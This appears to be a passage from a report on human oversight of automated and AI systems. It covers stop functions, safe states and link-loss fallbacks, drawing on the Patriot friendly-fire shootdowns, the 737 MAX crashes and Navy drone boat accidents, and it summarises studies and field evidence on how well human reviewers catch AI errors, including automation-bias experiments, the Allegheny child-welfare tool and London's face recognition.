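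A minute might have been enough for a crew with good information. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to this isolation, not to its software. The crew sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had never loaded the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The classification criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radar missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have.

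The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But holding fire would have been hard because the crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them.

After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so the batteries stayed in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing operations at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would fire by themselves once a launcher was ready. One battery fired, and the missile's seeker found the F-18 while searching for a ballistic missile.

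Standby was a kind of stop function, but it left a decision to fire pending, so lifting it approved a shot. The officer never knew he had approved one. The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement. Hawley considers that recommendation hindsight bias.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to get permission. Hawley says the change effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more missiles came.

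Losing that protection could have led to deaths, because Patriot had done well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, and the board judged that a "largely automatic" protocol designed for heavy missile attacks was a poor match for these conditions. It recommended more operator control, repairs to the identification system and safe return corridors for aircraft. The repairs and corridors may matter as much as the extra control, since they reduce what a crew has to work out in one minute.

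Ships' crews face the same problem. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

### Assumed and actual responses on the Boeing 737 MAX

The time condition is only as reliable as the figures designers use for how long people take to respond. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high. On both flights the sensor was wrong. MCAS acted by itself on bad data and left the pilots to override it, as an AI system could, although it did not use machine learning.

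The pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. Switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed the stabiliser's movement, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS began again five seconds later. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor from both MCAS and the pilots' own electric switches, which left the crew to adjust the stabiliser by hand. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes both crashes. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but this did not prevent the next one, and they only partly reversed the last few.

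Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise such a failure and act at once. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) gives the assumed response time as four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the regulator. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

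Real crews also faced a harder problem than the pilots in Boeing's safety trials. The trials reproduced the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In flight, that fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

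The optimistic assumption about pilot response time also weakened the aircraft's design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that it helped place an MCAS failure in the milder "major" category. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), points out that Boeing's rating did not require redundant sensors. MCAS therefore relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. When a Boeing engineer asked by email in 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but it quotes these emails directly.

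One flight before the crash, a different Lion Air crew met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, they noticed the pattern, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When he returned the switches to normal, the problem came back almost immediately, which gave him a clear test of the cause. He cut the motor out again and flew to the destination using the hand control. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings. The crew had overridden the system successfully, but the aircraft stayed in service, and the next crew had to solve the same problem from the beginning.

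### Choosing a safe state

The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but did not correct the imbalance it had already caused. The pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before the crash. The crew made two brief electric adjustments, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

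A safe state is one a system can stay in without causing serious harm while people work out what to do next. For the station camera, that state is "off". A police drone can land if nobody is underneath it. An airliner cannot safely be switched off in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying. Switching off a ship's defensive weapon can be safe in harbour but fatal to the crew during an attack. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each phase of use, and the stop control has to put the system into the one for the current phase.

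A stopped vehicle can still be dangerous. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault, Reuters reported. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California*, the stalled boat was apparently a Saronic Corsair and the other was built by BlackSea Technologies. Nobody was aboard either boat. A stop function for one vehicle in a group has to warn the others or stop them as well.

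A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy paused the exercise and added safety procedures.

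It is unclear why the drone received that command. The Navy did not tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, although The Maritime Executive attributes it to a human participant. Marine Link, in a reworded Reuters report, cites one anonymous source who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) repeats this explanation without adding evidence. In an opinion article, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the campaigner Anna Hehir (2026) writes that the drone escaped human control for "only three minutes", a figure that is not in the Navy's statement.

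The engine could respond to the command, whoever or whatever sent it, while a person was in a boat a rope's length ahead. Physically disconnecting the engine before towing would have made the command harmless. It would also have protected the captain better than a stop button, because he had very little time to press one.

### Reduced function and manual procedures

Instead of stopping completely, a system can often keep running the parts that people still have reason to trust. MCAS, for instance, could have compared the aircraft's two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, leaving the rest of the flight controls alone. A targeting aid whose location data has become unreliable could stop ranking photographs but still show them. The screen has to make the change obvious, or an analyst may mistake an unranked list for a ranked one.

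A manual procedure is the usual fallback when software stops altogether. For the watchlist, officers might carry photographs of the few most wanted people and compare faces themselves. They would find fewer people than the camera does, so the force has to decide in advance whom to look for. Officers also need regular practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave in her work on industrial operators, and the force has to keep enough staff. If it cut its station patrols when it bought the cameras, it may have nobody to carry out the procedure. Turning the software off for one afternoon a month would reveal such a shortage, though officers would miss some suspects during the test.

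These fallbacks begin only after a person or device detects the failure. The Royal Air Force had procedures for an aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the Tornado's crew could not use them because they had no warning of the fault. The British inquiry therefore led to recommendations for a check of the equipment after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way it could fail.

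### When the link to the overseer fails

A remote overseer cannot override a system that is unable to receive her commands. Engineers commonly have the control station send a short signal at regular intervals, so that the system can treat a gap as a lost link. They then have to choose how long a gap to tolerate. With a 3-second limit, a drone may abandon its task whenever it passes behind a building, but with a 30-second limit, a drone flying at 20 metres per second may travel 600 metres with nobody in charge.

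After that, the drone can hover, land, return to its starting point or carry on. Hovering is sensible for a brief interruption, but the battery limits how long it can last. Landing is dangerous over a road. Returning usually depends on satellite navigation, which an adversary may be jamming along with the radio, so the drone may need another way to navigate. For police surveillance, there seems to be no good reason to carry on, because losing sight of a suspect rarely does as much harm as an unsupervised flight over a crowd.

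Jamming makes the choice much harder for an armed drone. If it aborts whenever it loses the link, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap transmitter. If it continues alone, it has no human overseer while the enemy is interfering with it, and nobody can call it back if a school bus stops beside the target. Some Ukrainian drones continue alone, as the earlier discussion of fixed human roles described.

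What a drone should be allowed to do after its link fails depends largely on what a person had already approved. A designer could let it continue to a particular radar that an operator saw and approved 20 seconds earlier, since that carries out a recent human decision, but forbid it to search for a new target and make the decision itself. The approval could expire after a short time or outside a small area. People could still walk up to the radar in those 20 seconds, and the army would lose some chances to attack moving targets. But a person would still judge which target to attack, and commanders could adjust the time limit to how quickly the surroundings change.

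### A case where intervention worked

The best-known successful intervention happened in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches, reported a launch. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the country was already on alert for retaliation after its military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

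Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, saw the system report one missile and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

Several things made this possible. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had minutes rather than seconds. He had knowledge that the software lacked, since he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar, a separate source of evidence, showed no missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had reasons to doubt it, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs. Oko could raise an alarm but could not launch anything, so the Soviet response still depended on people further up the chain of command.

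Petrov later admitted that he had not been certain and had relied partly on instinct. Another officer might have passed on the warning as genuine, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would then have done. The case is good evidence that people can correct a machine when they have time and independent information. But people remember it because Petrov guessed correctly, so it is weak evidence that operators usually will.

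### Acceptance tests

An organisation can test most of these functions directly before it accepts a system. Timed drills come first because they replace an assumed response time with a measured one. Ordinary staff who will do the job should take part during an ordinary shift, without knowing when the fault will occur. The simulated fault should produce all its side effects, including the misleading alarms that Boeing left out. Testers should record each of the five steps separately, since a slow radio link and a confusing screen need different repairs.

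Hawley warns that training can turn into rote drills. When operational tests depart from the script, Patriot crews still make the kinds of mistakes seen in 2003, so the organisation should keep some scenarios secret and change them often.

If an operator succeeds in all of 30 independent drills, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 drills without a failure. Few organisations will run that many with a full crew, so most should claim little from a handful of successful demonstrations. Where one failure could kill people, a design that tolerates a slow response is a better use of resources than another hundred drills.

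In link-loss trials, testers cut the connection during every phase of the task, including on the ground, in transit, just after an approval and just before an irreversible action. They should try an intermittent link as well as a dead one, and jam satellite navigation at the same time. They also need to check what happens when the link returns, because a queued command could start an engine or resume an attack long after the reason for it has gone. The F-18 shootdown suggests a similar test for every hold or standby setting. Testers release the setting while an action is pending and confirm that nothing happens until a person gives a new command.

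The stop control must not depend on the component it has to stop. An on-screen button that relies on the program to close itself will fail if the program freezes. The same goes for a stop signal that shares a power supply, radio channel or sensor with the faulty part. Testers can check this by freezing the main computer, disconnecting its network and feeding it false data, pressing stop each time. For a drone, a separate receiver with its own battery could trigger a landing or a parachute. Software agents that can run on several machines need further measures, because switching off one machine may leave the agent running on others.

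Finally, testers should check what people can still do after they press stop. The 737 MAX cutout switches disconnected MCAS, so they would have passed a simple test of independence. But they also disabled the electric control, the pilots' quickest way to reverse what MCAS had done. A thorough test would therefore start from the worst position the software can create and continue until an ordinary crew has brought the aircraft back under control.

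## Testing whether reviewers catch errors before the system is used

Testing whether reviewers will know when to press a stop button takes longer than testing the button itself, because they have to face a fair number of errors before anyone can tell how many they catch. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, argued that organisations should use human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. To apply that rule, an organisation has to decide how good its reviewers must be, measure them on realistic cases, and compare the result with what the software would achieve alone.

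### How good a reviewer has to be

Rearranging the earlier formula for approval shows how much worse a missed error must be than an unnecessary override. Let Cw be the cost of letting a wrong output stand and Cr the cost of overturning a right one, with p, h and f standing as before for the error share, the hit rate and the false-override rate. If delay and the reviewer's time cost nothing, and overriding a wrong output always puts it right, review lowers the expected cost when

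Cw ÷ Cr > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (f ÷ h)

The two parts of the right side are the number of correct outputs for every wrong one and how readily the reviewer rejects correct outputs compared with wrong ones.

In an invented example, software labels 1,000 vehicles in drone photographs and gets 50 wrong. An analyst rejects 60% of the wrong labels and 4% of the right ones. She catches 30 errors but creates 38 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 58. Her review reduces the total harm only if accepting a wrong label does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A wrong label that could lead to a strike on a farm lorry would easily meet that condition.

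If the developer improves the software until only 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong, the same analyst catches 6 errors and creates about 40. Her review now helps only if the errors she catches are, on average, more than 6.6 times as harmful as the ones she creates. She is less useful than before, although her skill hasn't changed. She would probably catch fewer than 6, because errors are harder to spot when nearly every label is right.

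### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second analyst also checks every label, and either analyst can reject it. The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification gives each person this kind of veto. If the two work independently and are equally good, both miss a wrong label 40% × 40% = 16% of the time, so the hit rate rises to 84%. But a right label now needs both analysts to accept it, so the false-override rate also rises, from 4% to about 7.8%.

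An organisation could instead overturn a label only when both analysts reject it. The table compares the arrangements for 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong. Its last column gives the cost ratio needed if only 10 are wrong.

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-override rate | Errors caught | Errors created | Cw ÷ Cr must exceed | Same, at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
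| Two, either can reject | 84% | 7.8% | 42 | 74 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Two, both must reject | 36% | 0.16% | 18 | 1 or 2 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The second analyst's veto catches 12 more errors but overturns about 36 more right labels. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if Cw is more than about three times Cr, even though the two analysts together break even when Cw is 1.8 times Cr. Requiring both analysts to reject a label before it is overturned introduces very few new mistakes but leaves 32 wrong labels in place. This rule suits cases where overturning a right label is worse than keeping a wrong one.

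These figures depend on the two analysts missing different errors, but people with the same training who look at the same screen often miss the same ones. Suppose that 15 of the 50 wrong labels look so convincing that every analyst accepts them. One analyst can still reach a hit rate of 60% by catching 30 of the other 35. A second analyst then has only five catchable errors left and finds about four of them, so the hit rate rises to about 69% instead of 84%. If she still overturns 36 more right labels, Cw has to be more than eight times Cr for her review to be worthwhile.

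Hiding the first analyst's answer from the second prevents copying, but it doesn't help catch the 15 convincing errors. The second analyst needs different information to catch those. She might check the site's records while her colleague studies the photograph.

The formula also leaves out the time review takes. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each label needs 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to check 1,000 labels, compared with under six hours at twenty seconds each. Adding a second analyst doubles the total hours. Even with one analyst, the slower review takes more than five hours for each of the 30 errors caught, and about 28 hours per error if only 1% of the labels are wrong.

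Faster review seems worthwhile only if analysts still catch the same share of errors. If an organisation tests its analysts with ten minutes per label and then gives them twenty seconds in practice, it doesn't know what share they will catch.

### Wrong advice in simulated military tasks

Several experiments have measured how readily people change their minds when an AI disagrees with them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some identifying features hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser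 was an AI or a human analyst, had finished testing and training, and was right.

People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most, after adjusting for other differences. A little knowledge may make people more willing to defer, so a short briefing on AI may not be enough training for a reviewer. But the experiment didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so remaining differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

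Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring the errors. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, an estimated 8.3% of cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% of civilians.

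The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, while the civilians got 52%, barely above chance. The difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for background in AI. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and the cadets all came from one country.

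The figures also don't mean that cadets had a hit rate of nearly 92%. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it includes those in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. These participants didn't switch, but they didn't catch an error either. Similarly, the paper's finding that about 45% of rounds in both groups involved "algorithm aversion" (rejecting correct advice) isn't a false-override rate, because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

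Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. It might be in real life, but in this experiment the researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. A reviewer who relies on a vendor's assurance of thorough testing could make the same mistake.

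People did much worse in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 135 students, who met a robot in person or on a large screen, and 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then revise their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

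When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58% of the time and the online participants 67% of the time. After a disagreement, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Giving the robot a human-like body and manner made only a small difference. In the online experiment, people still reversed their answer 65% of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

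In both tasks, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, an order that had helped in the meal experiment. It did little to protect Holbrook's participants, probably because they had nothing to check the advice against. The symbol had vanished, their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In the easier aircraft rounds, by contrast, the relevant features were in the picture. The percentages from the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. Still, asking for a judgment first seems likely to help most when reviewers have their own evidence to return to.

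Asking reviewers how they use an AI's advice can't replace measuring how often they catch its errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, none of the people advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. These answers show their attitudes, but not how often they would have rejected bad advice.

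### Professionals and a discriminatory system

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice a faulty system. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it. The participants' own biases still affected their choices.

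Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, yet EU Policy Lab (2024) had said they "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts could be right if each decision was a choice between two people, because someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A better measure is whether reviewers agree less often when the software is wrong, and these professionals followed the discriminatory system no less often than the fair one.

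In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, this is partly a problem of intentions, which better screen design won't solve. Access to information is also a problem, because a loan officer who sees one woman turned down can't tell from that file alone whether the software treats women worse than men. The officer would need to see many decisions together. A test for discrimination should therefore include pairs of files that differ only in sex or another protected trait, and a systemic overseer should compare the results across all reviewers.

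### Comparing people, AI and the two together

People who review an AI's output may do better than people working without AI and still make the AI's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, in the standardised units explained earlier) but worse than humans alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

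Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using almost entirely new studies, all of generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong. The experiments also varied widely. But the two analyses used different methods and found the same pattern, so one faulty batch of data is unlikely to explain it.

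Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis could be compared with AI working alone. For the other 91%, readers can't tell whether the person improved on what the software would have achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. As in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the explanations could have produced those gains just by persuading people to follow the AI.

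In the vehicle example, the software alone gets 950 of 1,000 labels right. When one analyst can override it, 942 are right. If analysts working without the software would get 900 right, the combination is more accurate than analysts alone but less accurate than the software alone.

This would be a strong argument for removing the analyst if all mistakes were equally harmful. But suppose leaving a wrong label in place does five times as much harm as overturning a right one. The software's 50 errors do 250 units of harm. With the analyst, the 20 remaining errors do 100 units and the 38 right labels she overturns do 38, for a total of 138. She makes the results less accurate but much less harmful. Readers of a study that reports only average performance can't distinguish her from a reviewer who simply makes things worse.

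### When child-welfare staff overrode wrong scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts risk from public records and shows it as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

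A technical fault sometimes gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova to calculate the scores that staff should have seen. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory before it arrived, and 71% of such cases afterwards. They turned down 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it marked by mistake.

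They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Of the families investigated in this range, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low but only 15% of the rest, which suggests that the decisions to investigate showed good judgment.

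In mandatory cases, staff overrode only 43% of the wrong flags, so most of them still led to an investigation. The override rate for correctly calculated flags must have been somewhat below 34%, so the gap was not wide. By comparison, the analyst in the vehicle example was 15 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. However, overriding a correctly calculated flag was not always a mistake, since the caller might have given details that the tool didn't have, or the county might have investigated the family recently.

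Several conditions may explain why these staff did better than Holbrook's participants:

- They could hear the caller's account and look up the original records. When the tool used a zero by mistake, the correct entry was still available in another system.
- They had time to look, unlike participants who had a few seconds to study a picture.
- They had made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records themselves.
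- They could override most scores on their own authority, and even the mandatory ones with a supervisor's agreement.
- The tool showed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a summary of the inputs might have helped staff spot the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the full records.

The researchers couldn't test these conditions separately because they were studying past decisions. Some of the conditions may not last. Staff hired after 2016 have never done the job without the tool, so they may lose or never gain the skill that protected the county, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial operators.

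Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on its type. An attentive reviewer can find a faulty input because it contradicts the record on another screen. If the records themselves are out of date, they will mislead both the software and the reviewer. An analyst checking a site against a ten-year-old map entry faces this problem, however much time and experience she has.

### What laboratory tasks leave open

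Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. Participants could not call another unit or ask for a second photograph, and they had no commander waiting for an answer, no quota and no career to protect. They worked for minutes, while a real reviewer may use the same software for years, long enough to learn its weaknesses or to stop looking for them. The 58% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often drone crews follow bad advice.

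These differences don't all have the same effect. Training probably helped the cadets, but the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust their system. The bankers and recruiters did not follow the discriminatory AI any less, even though they were doing work close to their own jobs.

As in the explanation experiments, system errors were far more common in both military tasks than they would be in service, so the results probably overstate how well people would catch them there. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

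Kahn and colleagues describe their study of cadets, who are still students, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Laboratory studies can show which mistakes people are prone to and which designs are worth trying, but an organisation has to test its own reviewers to learn what they will do.

### A protocol for testing reviewers

An organisation has to set the pass mark before anyone sees results they might want to defend. The US Army's headset trials had no pass mark. The cost rule gives a minimum. Suppose an organisation expects 1% of outputs to be wrong, judges that letting a wrong output stand is five times as harmful as overturning a correct one, and accepts that reviewers will overturn 4% of correct outputs. Reviewers must then catch more than about 79% of errors to do more good than harm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the minimum falls to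 about 15%.

Breaking even is a low standard when errors can kill. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, 20 wrong outputs in every 1,000 still get through. The organisation should also set a limit on how many serious errors may remain after review. If no affordable arrangement meets that limit, the organisation should narrow the system's use or not use it. People whom the errors could harm, or their representatives, should have a say in both the limit and the cost ratio, because the organisation has an interest in setting both in its own favour.

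The test also has to match the aim of the oversight, such as handover, error detection or synergy, to use Gaube and colleagues' terms. Timed drills test handover. A test of error detection has to set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-override rate. A claim of synergy requires comparing people and software working together with each working alone.

Testers then plant errors among archived cases whose true answers they know from another source, such as fingerprints for a face match or a later site visit for a vehicle. The errors should resemble those the software makes. For a face search, a close lookalike is a better test than a stranger of a different age. Some errors should be omissions, where the software fails to flag something it should have. The aircraft experiments could not measure these, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. Because the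 cases are archived and the system is not yet live, a planted match cannot send a patrol after an innocent person.

During the test, reviewers should work at the pace they will have to keep in service, for full shifts, with the usual interruptions and rewards. They can know that they are being tested, but not how many errors the test contains or when the errors will appear.

Making planted errors as rare as real ones adds the most reviewing time. If reviewers catch 60% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 92 errors. If 1% of the system's outputs are wrong, matching that rate means reviewing about 9,200 cases, which takes 51 hours at twenty seconds each and more than 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. The true margin is wider if only a few reviewers take part, because one careless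 person can shift the result.

A compromise that takes less work is to run a small trial in which errors are as rare as in real use, alongside a larger trial with many more errors. The larger trial gives a more precise hit rate, but the organisation should treat that rate as an upper limit, since reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to stay alert. In either trial, the lower end of the margin of error should be above the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50% and reviewers catch 60% of 50 errors, the true rate could be as low as 46%, so they haven't yet passed.

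Testers should run the same cases through three arrangements: the software alone, people alone, and people with the software. They can assign reviewers at random to work with or without the software, and should make sure nobody sees the same case twice. They then add up the remaining mistakes in each arrangement, weighting each kind by the ratio chosen at the start. If people alone do best, the organisation does not need the software for this task. If the software alone does best, the organisation should reconsider what it asks reviewers to do. It might still keep them for certain kinds of case, such as photographs taken in poor light, if the results show they catch most errors there.

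When reviewers fail, more practice may not be enough. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers calling for mandatory oversight tests under the AI Act described their own experiment. Over several rounds, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. The Allegheny case suggests that it would be better to start by giving reviewers another source of evidence and the time to use it.

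After making changes, the organisation needs new cases for the next test, because reviewers will remember the old ones. It should also repeat the test when the developer updates the software, when the system moves to a new region or task, or when new staff replace people who learned the job without the system. The override rate in daily use can't replace these tests, because a low rate may mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking.

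## Running human review in policing and border control

Few police forces or border agencies publish tests of the kind just described. Most of the evidence about their reviewers comes from operational records, a few outside observers and investigations of failures. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes unusually detailed records of its use of live face recognition, and independent researchers watched its early trials from inside the control room.

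### From the camera to a street stop

Officers build a watchlist less than 24 hours before each deployment and delete it straight afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the list at about 17,000 people, whose pictures are mostly custody photographs. The cameras are mounted on vans or lamp posts. As in the station example, the software sends an alert when a face's similarity score, here between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold.

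| Stage | Who decides | What they have to go on | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Officers preparing the deployment | Police records and custody photographs | Leave out anyone who is no longer wanted |
| Threshold | The force, in advance | Test results | Fewer alerts or more, for everyone |
| Operator check | An officer in the van or a remote control room | The camera image and the watchlist image | Reject the match before anyone approaches |
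| Decision to stop | An officer on the street | The person, with a radioed description or the images on a handheld device | Let the person walk on |
| Identity check | The same officer | Documents, fingerprints, police databases | End the stop |

Only the first four stages can prevent a wrongful stop. The identity check limits the harm only if officers accept its result. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the software misidentified in 2024, showed officers several identity documents. They still held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, according to South West Londoner.

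A correct match can also lead to a stop that achieves little. Reuters watched a deployment in Victoria where the control van received an alert within the first hour. Officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said he was on the list because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

### Why a low false-alert rate can mislead

Suppose 30,000 people pass a camera and 15 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 12 of the 15 and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 30 people. Even at this low rate, 30 of the 42 alerts are wrong, because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. If the software improves to one false alert per 10,000 people, 3 of 15 alerts are wrong.

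The Metropolitan Police publishes its false-alert rate for live facial recognition (LFR) as a share of all the faces scanned. Its log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives a rate of 0.028% for Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, when the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. For an officer looking at an alert, the more useful figure was the share of alerts that were false, which was one in six.

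A low number of false alerts doesn't make a deployment worthwhile if few wanted people pass the camera. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. The technology produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests.

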